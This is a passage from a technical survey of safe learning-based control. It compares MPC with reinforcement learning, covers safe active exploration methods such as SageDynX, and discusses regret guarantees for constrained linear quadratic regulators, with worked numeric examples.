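Mittal and colleagues compared their controller with the demonstrator and with several reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum and a car. On the pendulum, the demonstrator was already optimal and the learned controller matched its stability. The car's more nonlinear dynamics made the demonstrator suboptimal. On the car, the learned controller did much better than all the reinforcement learning algorithms and used fewer samples, even though it learned only from recorded data while those algorithms could experiment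 freely. But only penalties or early termination discouraged the algorithms from breaking constraints. Mittal and colleagues could not include constrained policy optimisation, a method designed for constraints, because they had no working implementation.

### Comparisons with model-free learning

MPC and model-free reinforcement learning are difficult to compare fairly because MPC usually starts with a model. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a set of simulations, to make such comparisons easier. It contains a cart with a pole and two simplified quadrotors, one that only moves up and down and another that moves in a vertical plane. The simulations apply the same constraints and disturbances to every method. Methods that need a model can use the supplied equations of motion, and the experimenter can make those equations wrong by a chosen amount.

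In simulations for their survey, Brunke and colleagues gave MPC a model that overestimated a planar quadrotor's mass and moment of inertia by 50%. The model predicted a sluggish response to full thrust, and MPC using this model alone quickly broke a position constraint. With a GP trained on 800 measurements, or 80 seconds of flight, MPC stabilised the quadrotor and kept a safety margin from the constraint based on the GP's uncertainty.

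The cart-pole comparison included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm, and two versions of it that accounted for the constraint. One version added a penalty near the limit, and the other corrected actions before the cart carried them out. Both reached the same final performance as plain PPO with far fewer violations. Correcting actions led to the fewest violations but required careful tuning. Each of the three learners used more than nine hours of simulated experience, about 400 times as much as the GP.

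That ratio compares different tasks, and the GP only had to correct an existing model while PPO started with none. Brunke and colleagues say they do not mean to rank the methods. The difference in data also matters less in simulation than on a real quadrotor, which would have to fly for nine hours and survive every constraint violation. Yuan and colleagues report that their simulator runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so it can produce nine hours of experience in under an hour.

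*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) compares model-based and model-free methods on tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Its model-based method learns the dynamics from scratch and uses MPC to choose actions. In one task it converged after 10,000 steps, the first 5,000 of which were random actions. TRPO-L, a constrained model-free algorithm, needed 4 million steps, which is 400 times as many, although the paper reports a factor of 40. Over the first 10,000 steps, the model-free methods also violated the constraints orders of magnitude more often.

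This comparison is better evidence that a model saves data, because neither method was given one in advance. It is not evidence for the safe methods in this family, because the robot has no protection during its initial 5,000 random actions and the planner has no proven way to return to safety afterwards.

Race cars provide some evidence from hardware. Rosolia and Borrelli report that learning MPC, with a model fitted by local linear regression, drove a one-tenth-scale car at the limit of its handling. They also cite a 1/43-scale car that another group raced using MPC with a GP model. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) applies learning MPC to races against other cars. At the limit of handling, the tyres have almost no grip to spare, so these controllers were not sacrificing much speed to caution. Measuring what learning contributed would require racing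 the same car with the original model and with the learned one. The theorem on falling costs doesn't fully cover racing, because it assumes that every run starts from the same state, whereas a car on a flying lap starts at whatever speed it had at the end of the previous lap.

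## Choosing safe actions that give information

In *passive learning*, a controller refits its model after every run, using only the states and actions it encountered while performing the task. A controller that uses *active exploration* also chooses some actions to learn about the dynamics, whether or not they help with the task. Koller and colleagues warn that a controller that only follows its best current plan may never collect data the task requires.

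### A safe controller that never improves

Suppose a car drives the same lap repeatedly. The usual route takes 10 seconds. A short cut would reduce the lap to 8 seconds, but it has a bend that is safe only if the tyres' friction coefficient is at least 0.6. The true coefficient is 0.8, but the controller's error bounds only place it between 0.4 and 1.0. The usual route never needs a coefficient above 0.3, so the tyres don't slip and the car moves in the same way whatever the coefficient is within those bounds. Repeating the usual route therefore doesn't narrow them.

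The car could measure its grip by braking hard on a straight. This is safe for every grip value within the bounds, but it lengthens that lap from 10 seconds to 13. A controller that minimises the time of each lap separately will never run this test, so it stays safe but loses 2 seconds on every lap. With a single braking test, the first 100 laps would take 805 seconds instead of 1,000.

Optimism about performance doesn't help if the controller must still prove every plan safe. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point as Vignola, that optimism is not enough under constraints. Even on the most favourable assumption about grip, a lap with a braking test takes 13 seconds. A planner that accounts for future measurements, as Srinivasan's does, could in principle show that the test is worthwhile. It would have to plan at least three laps ahead, because a test lap and one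 fast lap still take longer than two ordinary ones.

As and colleagues also object that a learner with a safety filter can still explore arbitrarily badly. The filter would allow the car to brake hard, but it gives the learner no reason to try braking hard.

### Costs that happen to favour uncertain states

In their cart-pole test, Koller and colleagues tried to encourage exploration through the cost function. The controller minimised the expected value of

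$$c(x) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (x-x_g)^\top W (x-x_g)\right),$$

where $x_g$ is the goal and the matrix $W$ sets the scale. Near the goal this cost behaves like a squared distance, and far away it levels off at 1.

With a single state variable and $W = 1$, a predicted state 3 units from the goal has an expected cost of 0.989 when the prediction is certain and 0.925 when it has a standard deviation of 1, because an uncertain prediction leaves some chance of landing near the goal. At the goal, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.29. An ordinary squared distance would penalise uncertainty equally everywhere.

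With this cost, the controller favors actions with uncertain outcomes when it predicts a poor result anyway. These actions produce data, but the cost doesn't account for how useful the data will be later. The car in the example still wouldn't test its brakes, because braking doesn't bring it closer to the finish, however much grip it has.

### Maximum uncertainty with a way back

The simplest active rule is to measure where the model is least certain. With a GP, one measurement at an input with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives $\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)$ units of information about the error, which rises with $\sigma$. Koller and colleagues add the requirement of a safe return:

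$$\max_{x,u}\; \sum_j \sigma_{n,j}(x,u) \quad \text{subject to a valid plan that starts with } (x,u) \text{ and ends in } \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{n,j}$ is the model's standard deviation for the $j$-th state variable after $n$ measurements. This greedy rule provably comes close to the most informative choice of measurements if there is no return constraint and the learner can measure anywhere. The proof doesn't cover the constrained version. Berkenkamp and colleagues also measure the most uncertain pair, but use a Lyapunov level set instead of the return plan.

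How far the learner can explore depends on the length of its return plan. The earlier one-dimensional system has errors of up to 0.1 and the safe set $|x|\le 1$. If plans use no feedback and actions are limited to $|u|\le 0.5$, a one-step plan can guarantee a return from at most $|x| = 1.17$, a three-step plan from 1.42 and a six-step plan from 1.67. Seven-step plans are never valid with this error bound, as calculated earlier. If new data halve the bound, eight-step plans become valid and the limit rises to 1.96. A learner therefore does best with short plans at first and longer ones later.

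Koller and colleagues found the same pattern on a simulated pendulum. They started with 25 measurements that the backup controller had collected inside the safe set, and compared how much information about the model's error they gained with return plans of one to five steps. In the first experiment, the learner could place the pendulum in any state from which a return plan existed before each measurement.

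With one-step plans, the learner could barely leave the safe set. Its measurements clustered near the upright position, and the information gained soon levelled off. Four-step plans covered a much larger region and gave the best result. Five-step plans made the learner too cautious, because the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan was too large to fit easily into the safe set. Longer plans overtook short ones only once the model had improved. Koller and colleagues suggest adapting the plan length during operation, for instance by lengthening it when the information gained levels off.

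The second experiment had no resets. The pendulum started in the safe set, and the controller ran for 200 steps, updating the model after each. Three-step and four-step plans gave similar results after 50 steps, but by step 200 the four-step plans gave clearly better results. Five-step plans did only slightly worse than four-step plans.

In this experiment, Koller and colleagues also tried adding a separate five-step performance plan. It maximized the total uncertainty along its path, with a penalty for straying from the safety plan. This improved exploration for every length of return plan except one step, probably because the original objective counts only the uncertainty of the next action and so doesn't reward heading for an uncertain region several steps away.

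These results appear only in plots, with no numbers in the text, and they measure information rather than task performance. Koller and colleagues also describe a motor too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle, but with the printed mass and length, gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.74 newton-metres, which is below the motor's printed limit of 1. The simulation may have used scaled units.

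### Exploring until the goal is within reach

Trying to reduce all uncertainty can waste time on regions the task doesn't require. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) have a robot explore only until it can plan a safe path to its goal region. Part of the robot's dynamics is unknown, for example because it has picked up a payload of unknown mass. The controller first looks for a plan that reaches the goal safely under every model consistent with the data. If it finds one, it carries it out. Otherwise it follows a trajectory that gathers information and ends in the safe set, updates the model and tries again. The next trajectory can start from there, so nobody has to reset the robot.

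Lew and colleagues train a neural network model beforehand on data from many versions of the robot. On the real robot, they update only the last layer's weights. The prediction is linear in these weights, so the error bounds have the same form as those for a GP. The bounds are also tight enough to use as derived, and Lew and colleagues planned with the theoretical bound for a simulated robot arm, whereas the groups using GPs had fixed $\beta$ at 2.

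To choose a trip, the controller adds up the information each step would give at the model's current uncertainty. This overcounts repeated measurements. In the earlier GP example, a first measurement gave 2.3 units of information and a repeat at the same input gave only 0.34, but this method would count 4.6 for the pair. An exact calculation would have to update the model along the plan, but Lew and colleagues found the simple sum good enough to guide exploration.

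They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot satisfies all its constraints throughout the run, however long it lasts, and the controller can always find another exploratory trip. The robot also reaches the goal if a safe plan to the goal eventually exists, but the theorem doesn't show that exploration will produce one. It also assumes that the network can represent the true dynamics exactly, that its initial uncertainty is large enough, and that the backup controller keeps the robot in the safe set for every possible payload.

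Lew and colleagues tested the method on a simulated free-flyer, a robot that uses gas thrusters to move in a plane. The robot had to carry a payload past obstacles to a goal. The total mass varied between 25 and 60 kg, and the centre of mass could be off by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. The table gives the share of 250 random problems in which the robot met every constraint and reached the goal.

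| Controller | Exploratory trips (high noise) | Success, low noise | Success, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, $\delta = 0.1$ | 2.4 | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Full method, $\delta = 0.5$ | 2.0 | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| Heads for the goal, trusting the average model | 0 | 19.6% | 37.2% |
| Explores, but with generic features instead of the trained network | 1.0 | 59.6% | 54.4% |

At $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 90%. The full method achieved this, but only barely under high noise. The controller with generic features was designed for the same rate and fell far short. Lew and colleagues attribute this to features that could not represent the true dynamics, which made the bounds wrong and caused the controller to head for the goal too early.

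The controller without exploration failed in most runs, but it differs from the full method in two ways, since it takes no trips and ignores uncertainty about the payload. Its better result under high noise probably has to do with the second difference, because allowing for larger disturbances gives it wider margins, which absorb some of the model's error. Measuring what active exploration adds would require a controller that has the same bounds and safe returns but chooses its trips at random.

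### Exploring the safe set before pursuing reward

As and colleagues separate exploration from the task completely. The dynamics are unknown, while the reward and the safety cost are known functions of state and action. The machine restarts after each episode. A policy counts as safe if its expected safety cost over an episode stays below a limit $d$, so the safety guarantee has the same weakness as Vignola's.

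For a fixed number of episodes, the learner ignores the reward and runs the known safe policy whose predicted trajectory has the highest total model uncertainty. It predicts each trajectory using the most favourable model the data allow. Afterwards, it maximises reward over the safe policies it has found.

The set of safe policies can grow because evidence that one policy is safe is also evidence about similar policies. Let the limit on expected cost be $d = 1$, and suppose that a known policy has an expected cost of at most 0.9 under every model the data allow. A new policy then qualifies as safe if its difference from the known one can add at most 0.1 to the expected cost. If better data lower the known policy's worst case to 0.3, the new policy can add up to 0.7. The learner therefore benefits from reducing uncertainty about a policy even if it will never use that policy for the task,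 as in the car's braking test.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode stays within the limit on expected cost and, after enough episodes, the chosen policy is also within $\epsilon$ of the best policy the learner could reach by a given number of such expansions. The required number of episodes may be very large, because the bound grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

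They let the learner explore a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes with a GP model, then used the model to plan a swing-up. The learner incurred no safety cost during exploration. A version that relied on the average model violated the constraints, as did OPAX, an active exploration method without safety constraints. Staying safe left the learner with a lower final reward than either.

For tasks in which a simulated robot navigates from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks. For the first 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, the learner collected data with no penalty for safety violations. It therefore didn't start from a policy known to be safe, and the theorem doesn't apply. Across ten repetitions, the learner broke the constraints far less after this phase than the comparison methods did, but it earned slightly less reward than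 the best of them.

The clearest test of exploration used three navigation tasks in which the robot received a reward only for reaching its goal. As and colleagues compared their learner, which explored first, with a greedy version that pursued this reward from the start. The greedy version did much worse in all three tasks. On a cart-pole swing-up with similarly rare rewards, they also tested a learner that took random actions and an optimistic one that added a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. The random learner did not produce a good enough model, even though it was free to explore unsafely at first. The optimistic learner found a useful policy, but a worse one than the learner that explored first.

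### When the probability of a safe return is also unknown

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, assume less prior knowledge. They consider a system with random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent air, without a prior model of it. The learner chooses from a family of controllers with a few adjustable parameters, at least one of which is known to be safe. From data, it estimates how the state is distributed at each moment, the probability that the state is safe, and the probability that the run ends in a region from which a reset is possible. It considers only controllers whose safety and reset probabilities are high enough even at the lower end of their error bounds, and runs the one whose estimates are most uncertain. It stops when the uncertainty is below a threshold $\eta$ for all of these controllers.

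The learner needs resets because it must run each controller many times from the same starting conditions to estimate probabilities. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a finite number of controllers, and that all the controllers tried are safe with the chosen confidence. If the dynamics are smooth enough, the number of controllers grows at most like $\eta^{-3}$, and the number of runs the theorem requires for each controller grows like $\eta^{-9}$. Halving $\eta$ can therefore mean 8 times as many controllers and 512 times as many runs of each, or about 4,000 times as many runs in total.

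In their formal definition of safety, Brogat-Motte and colleagues only require the system to be safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at each moment. This is weaker than their description of safety as whole trajectories staying in the safe region, because the probability of staying safe throughout a run can be lower than $1-\varepsilon$.

In an experiment by Brogat-Motte and colleagues, a simulated vehicle sets off in one direction, turns to a second and then heads back. It has to stay inside a square 20 units wide, part of which has strong random disturbances, and finish within 2.5 units of the centre. The learner chose the two directions 1,000 times. The researchers then compared the predicted safety of 1,000 controllers with estimates from repeated simulation.

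| Permitted probability of being unsafe | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, since predicting 0.5 for every controller would give an error of at most 0.25. The error is probably this large because this kind of regression predicts values near zero far from its data, so controllers the learner never reached appear certain to fail, though many are safe. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees accuracy only for the controllers that the learner has certified. But it suggests that with a strict limit, the learner didn't discover most of the safe controllers.

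In all the methods so far, the engineer can state in advance which states are unsafe. In their 2024 work on safe guaranteed exploration, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues studied the reverse case, where the dynamics are known but the constraints are not.

### Safe regions that exploration cannot connect

Suppose a cart moves along a line on which only the positions from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 are safe. It starts at 0.5 and can move at most half a unit per step. To reach the right-hand interval, it must land somewhere between 1 and 2 on the way, so no safe controller can get there, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. If the reward per step is 1 in the left interval and 10 in the right, a policy that receives 1 per step is still optimal among the safe policies from that start.

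A gap can also stop a learner that is able to cross it. If the cart is replaced by a machine that hops, only its landing points have to be safe. An action $u$ between −1 and 1 moves the machine by $\theta u$. The true value of $\theta$ is 1.2, but the learner knows only that it lies between 0.8 and 1.4. A full hop from position 1 would land safely at 2.2, but as far as the learner knows, it could land at 1.8, in the gap. The learner can't test a full hop to the right because no starting point in the left-hand interval guarantees a safe landing for every possible $\theta$.

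The learner can test half a hop from 0, which lands between 0.4 and 0.7. The measured distance is 0.6, so $\theta = 1.2$. The learner now knows that a full hop from 1 is safe and that the same hop in reverse leads back. The test works because the model assumes that distance is proportional to the action. If the kernel treated half hops and full hops as nearly unrelated, the test would give almost no information about full hops, and the learner would stay on the left forever.

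The guarantees above all allow for this. Lew and colleagues note that if obstacles block every path to the goal, their robot keeps exploring around its safe set indefinitely without violating a constraint. Brogat-Motte and colleagues say that exploration may stop within the connected group of safe controllers that contains the initial one. The optimality result of As and colleagues holds only relative to policies reachable through a chain of similar safe policies.

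Their practical algorithm drops the chain and accepts any policy whose expected cost is within the limit under every model in its current set. They state that this makes the set of accepted policies smaller, but it can also admit a policy unlike any of the certified ones if the model predicts its outcome well enough. As with the half hop, a model that generalises can let the learner cross a gap between safe policies.

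Otherwise, an engineer has to supply a safe starting point on the far side of the gap. As et al. and Brogat-Motte et al. both allow the initial safe set to have separate parts. If the gap separates two groups of controllers that start from the same state, the learner can switch groups between episodes. If it separates two groups of states, as it does for the rolling cart, someone has to carry the machine across.

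## Guarantees of near-optimal performance with unknown dynamics

A learner that explores safely may still finish with a poor policy, or lose a lot of time before it finds a good one. Researchers have proved two kinds of bound on these losses.

One limits *regret*, the total loss compared with using the best policy from the start. If $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $c^\star$ is the best policy's average cost per step, then

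$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t - T c^\star.$$

In the example of the car with a shortcut, the best lap takes 8 seconds. A controller that never tests its brakes loses 2 seconds per lap, so its regret reaches 200 seconds after 100 laps and keeps growing. A controller that tests them on one lap loses 5 seconds on that lap, and its regret then stays at 5 seconds. In noisy systems, regret usually never stops growing, but its growth can slow down. If it grows like $\sqrt T$, for example from 10 after 100 steps to 100 after 10,000, the average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

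The other kind of bound guarantees a near-optimal policy after a finite time. It doesn't limit how much the learner loses before then, but the learner can use it to decide when to stop exploring.

### Linear systems with constraints

The theory is most complete for linear systems with quadratic costs. In these systems, the next state is $Ax + Bu + w$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the action, $A$ and $B$ are unknown matrices, and $w$ is a bounded random disturbance. *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018) added limits on the state and the action.

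The learner starts with rough estimates of $A$ and $B$ and bounds on their errors. It designs a controller $K$ that respects the limits for every system within these bounds, and adds bounded random noise $\eta$ to each action, so $u = Kx + \eta$. Without the noise, the learner could not tell some systems apart. In the one-dimensional example, the policy $u = -0.7x$ makes both $1.2x + u$ and $0.85x + 0.5u$ equal to $0.5x$.

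Searching for $K$ directly is hard because the state after $k$ steps depends on powers of $A + BK$. Dean and colleagues instead search for the effect that each past disturbance should have on the current state and action. The state is linear in these effects, so the problem becomes convex and a solver can reliably find the best solution. Model errors act like a larger disturbance, so the design tightens the limits to allow for them. Finding a solution proves that the controller is safe, so the engineer doesn't have to construct a safe set.

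After $T$ steps, the learner fits $A$ and $B$ by least squares and designs its final controller. With high probability, the relative excess cost of this controller (measured on the square root of the average cost) is at most about

$$C\,\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{\frac{n+d}{T}}\,(1+M) + M.$$

Here $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_\eta$ are the sizes of the disturbance and the added noise, $n$ and $d$ are the numbers of state and action variables, and $C$ depends on the true system and, weakly, on the confidence level. Four times as much data halves the first term. More added noise also reduces it, but leaves less room within the limits. $M$ is the relative loss in performance from tightening the limits. It drops to zero once the model is accurate enough, unless the best controller reaches a limit, in which case $M$ stays positive as long as any model error remains.

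In a simulation, Dean and colleagues controlled a mass that a force pushes along a line, starting with model errors of up to 0.1. They computed $M$ for different error sizes. With errors of 0.05 or more, the tightened problem behind $M$ had no solution, so the cost bound did not apply. With errors of 0.03 or less, $M$ was close to zero. The limits therefore mainly affected whether the cost bound applied.

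According to *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021), this learner keeps the same controller until it has finished collecting data. That paper's algorithm improves the controller during a single run, and its regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. A simple calculation gives the same rate. Suppose a learner loses 1 unit per step while it explores for $S$ steps, and then $1/\sqrt S$ per step for about $T$ steps. Its total loss is $S + T/\sqrt S$. For a million steps, the loss is smallest, about 18,900, when the learner explores for about 6,300 steps.

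*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) improves the regret rate to $\sqrt T$ for systems with one state variable and noise that can take a wide range of values. A 2025 sequel with the same title proves this rate for all sub-Gaussian noise, which includes bounded and Gaussian noise. No algorithm can do better in general, because regret of order $\sqrt T$ is already unavoidable in the unconstrained problem, which is a special case with very loose limits. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) reports the $\sqrt T$ rate for constraints that hold with a set probability at each time step.

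These results also define the best policy differently. Dean and colleagues compare their learner with the best safe linear controller, while the 2025 paper uses truncated linear controllers, which correct the action when it would break a limit. Suppose the next state is $1.2x + u$ plus a disturbance of up to 0.5, and the state must stay within ±0.6. The predicted next state must then lie within ±0.1. A linear policy has to achieve this even at $x = 0.6$, so it must apply at least $-1.03x$ everywhere. A truncated policy can apply the smaller input $-0.79x$ up to about $|x| = 0.25$ and push harder only beyond that. A learner with low regret against the best linear policy can therefore still perform worse than the best truncated policy, and more learning won't close that gap.

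### Bayesian MPC and unsafe episodes

*Bayesian model predictive control* (2020) extends regret analysis to MPC. The engineer supplies a model with unknown parameters $\theta$ and a probability distribution over them, based for instance on production tolerances. At the start of each episode, the controller updates this distribution with all the data so far, draws one value of $\theta$ from it, and runs MPC as if that value were correct. Early draws differ widely, so the controller tries varied behaviour and collects informative data. As data accumulates, the draws cluster around the true value.

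In the car example, suppose the grip is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0. The first draw then exceeds 0.6 with probability two thirds. If it does, the controller takes the short cut immediately, and the car skids if the true grip is 0.5.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020), in *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control*, made the method more cautious and analysed its regret. They compare the learner with the same MPC controller given the true parameters, and average over the engineer's distribution. Given the data, the true parameters and the drawn ones have the same distribution, so a controller that knew the true parameters would earn, on average, what the learner's controller would earn if the drawn model were correct. Average regret therefore equals the average gap between predicted and actual reward, and the learner can observe this gap.

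The gap depends on the model's one-step errors and on how fast future reward changes with the state. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that this rate of change is bounded for linear dynamics with concave rewards and linear constraints, and give sufficient conditions for nonlinear systems. For posterior sampling without safety constraints, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* (2020) proves regret of order $H^{3/2} d\sqrt T$, where $H$ is the episode length and $d$ is the number of state and action variables.

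The cautious version may still have unsafe episodes. It plans with state limits tightened by a margin and penalizes exceeding them. An episode that breaks the real limits exceeds the tightened ones by at least the margin. If the penalty is large enough, each unsafe episode adds at least a fixed amount to the regret, so a bound on regret also bounds the expected number of unsafe episodes. For example, if each unsafe episode adds at least 10 and the total regret is at most 200, the expected number is no more than about 20.

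This bound assumes that the MPC controller with the true parameters has an expected penalty of zero. Since penalties are never negative, this means no disturbance may push the system past the tightened limits. The system model allows Gaussian noise, which would violate this condition because it is unbounded. If regret keeps growing, so does the bound on the expected number of unsafe episodes. Such a bound is not enough for a machine that cannot survive one failure.

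### Why a missed target is still informative

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* presents SageDynX, an algorithm that keeps a system with nonlinear dynamics safe at every step and guarantees near-optimal performance. Prajapat and colleagues describe their results as the first of their kind. The system learns in a single run without resets.

When the dynamics are unknown, the learner can't steer exactly to a chosen state. SageDynX therefore makes plans that are safe under every dynamics model within the error bounds and reach an informative state under at least one of those models.

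In the earlier example, the cart moves by $\theta u$, with $\theta$ between 0.9 and 1.1. If the learner has no data about position 1.1, it can make the favourable assumption that $\theta = 1.1$ and choose $u = 1$ to move the cart there. If the cart reaches 1.1, the learner can take a measurement there. If the cart stops at 0.9 instead, the learner knows that $\theta = 0.9$.

The general proof relies on how fast errors accumulate. If each one-step prediction is wrong by at most $e$, and the dynamics under the policy have Lipschitz constant $L$, then after $h$ steps the predicted and true states differ by at most

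$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}).$$

The table gives this bound for a one-step error of 0.01. The longer horizon is the one Prajapat and colleagues use in their experiments.

| Lipschitz constant $L$ | After 10 steps | After 31 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.096 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 5,750 |

If the true path strays further than the bound allows, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along it, and the measurement there was informative. If the path stays close, the machine gets near the uncertain state it was aiming for. Let $w_n(x,u)$ be the width of the model's error bounds after $n$ updates. To guarantee at least one measurement where the width is $\epsilon_c$ or more, the planner has to aim for a width of at least

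$$\epsilon_d = \epsilon_c + L_w\,(\epsilon_c + \bar\eta)\sum_{i=0}^{H_c-1}(L+L_w)^i,$$

where $L_w$ is the Lipschitz constant of the width, $\bar\eta$ the largest possible noise and $H_c$ the length of the plan. The growth factor is $L + L_w$ instead of $L$ because the width also changes as the two paths separate. With $L = 1$, $L_w = 0.1$, no noise and 31 steps, the planner must aim for a width of 0.19 to guarantee a measurement at 0.01.

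### Learning all the dynamics that matter for safety

Prajapat and colleagues first analyse a learner with no task. It repeatedly looks for a plan that returns to the safe set under all possible dynamics and reaches a width of $\epsilon_d$ under some of them. It carries out the whole plan, updates the model, and stops when no such plan exists. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

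- The system meets its constraints at all times.
- The learner stops after at most $n^*$ plans.
- It can then prove the safety of every policy that is truly safe with a margin $\epsilon$, returns to the safe set within the horizon, and is connected to the policies it could already certify. It may need a few extra steps to reach the policy's starting state.

The number $n^*$ is the largest that satisfies

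$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\gamma_{n^*}} \le \frac{8H_c}{\epsilon_c^2\,\ln(1 + H_c/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)},$$

with $\beta$ the factor that scales the model's standard deviation, as before, and $\gamma$ the information capacity. Unlike the bound of Berkenkamp and colleagues, this one doesn't grow with the number of grid points. It is still very large. With 31-step plans, noise of 0.1, $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, $\beta = 11.3$ and $\gamma = 50$, it permits about 20 million plans, and $\gamma$ would be larger by then.

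### How SageDynX decides when to stop

Most tasks don't require such thorough learning. SageDynX therefore keeps an upper and a lower bound on the reward that a safe policy can achieve, and explores until they are close. Let $R(x_0, f; \pi)$ be the expected total reward over $H$ steps from state $x_0$ under dynamics $f$. Each round has four parts:

1. **The optimistic problem.** The algorithm maximises $R(x_0, f; \pi)$ over all starting states in the safe set, all dynamics within the error bounds, and all policies that would be safe with margin $\epsilon$ under those dynamics. As long as the error bounds hold, no policy that is truly safe with this margin can earn more.
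2. **The pessimistic problem.** It considers only policies that are safe under all possible dynamics, and maximises
$$R(x_0, \mu_n; \pi) - L_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{H-1}\big].$$
The first term is the reward that the average model $\mu_n$ predicts. The second is the most that model errors could take away from it, where $L_r$ is the reward's Lipschitz constant and $d_h$ bounds the distance between the predicted and true states after $h$ steps. This bound starts at $d_0 = 0$ and grows by the rule $d_{h+1} = L\,d_h + w_n(x_h, \pi(x_h))$. The result is a reward that the policy is certain to achieve in expectation.
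3. **The stopping test.** If the certain reward is within $K\epsilon$ of the optimistic one, where $K$ is a constant from the proof, the machine returns to the safe set, moves to the chosen starting state and uses the pessimistic policy.
4. **The exploration step.** Otherwise, the algorithm looks for a safe plan that reaches a width of $\epsilon_d$. The machine follows it until it has taken an informative measurement, and then replans from where it is. If it finds no such plan from its current state, it returns to the safe set and tries again from there.

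In the car example, the optimistic plan takes 8 seconds per lap and the certain one takes 10. This gap exceeds a tolerance of half a second, so the controller has to explore by testing its brakes. After the test, both plans take 8 seconds and the controller stops exploring. If there were also a gravel road on which a lap would take at least 10.3 seconds even with perfect grip, the controller could stop exploring without ever driving on it.

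The theorem also covers less well-directed exploration, because any safe plan with enough uncertainty qualifies. For example, a controller could study the gravel road before it tests its brakes. Prajapat and colleagues suggest choosing measurements near the optimistic path, which should help in practice but doesn't improve the worst-case bound.

By their Theorem 2, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every planning problem has a solution, the system always meets its constraints, and the algorithm stops within the same $n^*$ rounds. The final policy's reward is then within $K\epsilon$ of that of the best policy in the class that Theorem 1 describes. This directly addresses the complaint about neglected optimisation, since the learner stops only when its policy is provably close to the best in that class.

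### A lower bound on the data required

To find out whether a better algorithm could learn much faster, Prajapat and colleagues consider a simple special case. The next state depends only on the action, and the reward is the state itself. Finding the best action is then a standard problem of optimising an unknown function from noisy values, for which lower bounds already exist. Their Theorem 3 concludes that any algorithm with this kind of guarantee needs a number of samples of at least the order of

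$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac{B}{\epsilon}\Big)^{n_x/2}$$

for the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions. Here $n_x$ is the number of state variables and $B$ the bound on the RKHS norm. (In the special case used for the proof, the unknown function depends on the action, so the exponent should strictly count action variables.) For Matérn kernels the logarithm gives way to a power, $(B/\epsilon)^{n_x/\nu}$, where $\nu$ measures smoothness.

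Any algorithm thus needs at least about a hundred times as much data to reach a tolerance ten times smaller. The upper bound for SageDynX with the squared exponential kernel is of order $\epsilon^{-2}(\ln(1/\epsilon))^{2n_x}$, which differs from the lower bound only in the exponent of the logarithm. With four state variables, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, however, the logarithmic factor is 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in the upper bound.

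### What the theorems assume

The controller must be able to move the system from any state in the safe set to any other within a fixed number of steps, without leaving the set, whatever the true dynamics are. The near-optimality result also requires the model to be accurate to within $\epsilon_c$ for every allowed action in the safe set before learning starts. For example, a car whose safe set contains only low speeds would need an accurate model of full throttle and full steering at those speeds. The learner needs this accuracy because the system must be able to reach the particular state where the final policy begins.

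The theorems also require a known norm bound $B$ and bounded noise. Prajapat and colleagues concede that planning for the worst possible noise may be conservative, and suggest using weaker probabilistic constraints instead.

Noise also limits how small $\epsilon$ can be. Suppose $L = 1$, $L_w = 0.1$, the noise is at most 0.001 and the policy's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The formulas in the proof of Theorem 1 then require $\epsilon$ to be at least 0.13 for 10-step plans and about 14 for 31-step plans. The comparison policies must also stay at least $\epsilon$ from every limit, so a value of 14 could leave no policy to compare with. In the pendulum experiment, for instance, the allowed angles span only 3.3 radians.

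This problem arises when errors grow along the plan. For learning without constraints, Kakade and colleagues proved regret bounds in 2020 that grow only polynomially with the horizon. Prajapat and colleagues explain that in the linear quadratic case, Kakade's assumptions require a stabilising policy, which corresponds to $L < 1$, and that their own bound is also polynomial under this condition. Feedback that makes nearby trajectories converge would therefore both keep the predicted sets small and help the performance guarantee.

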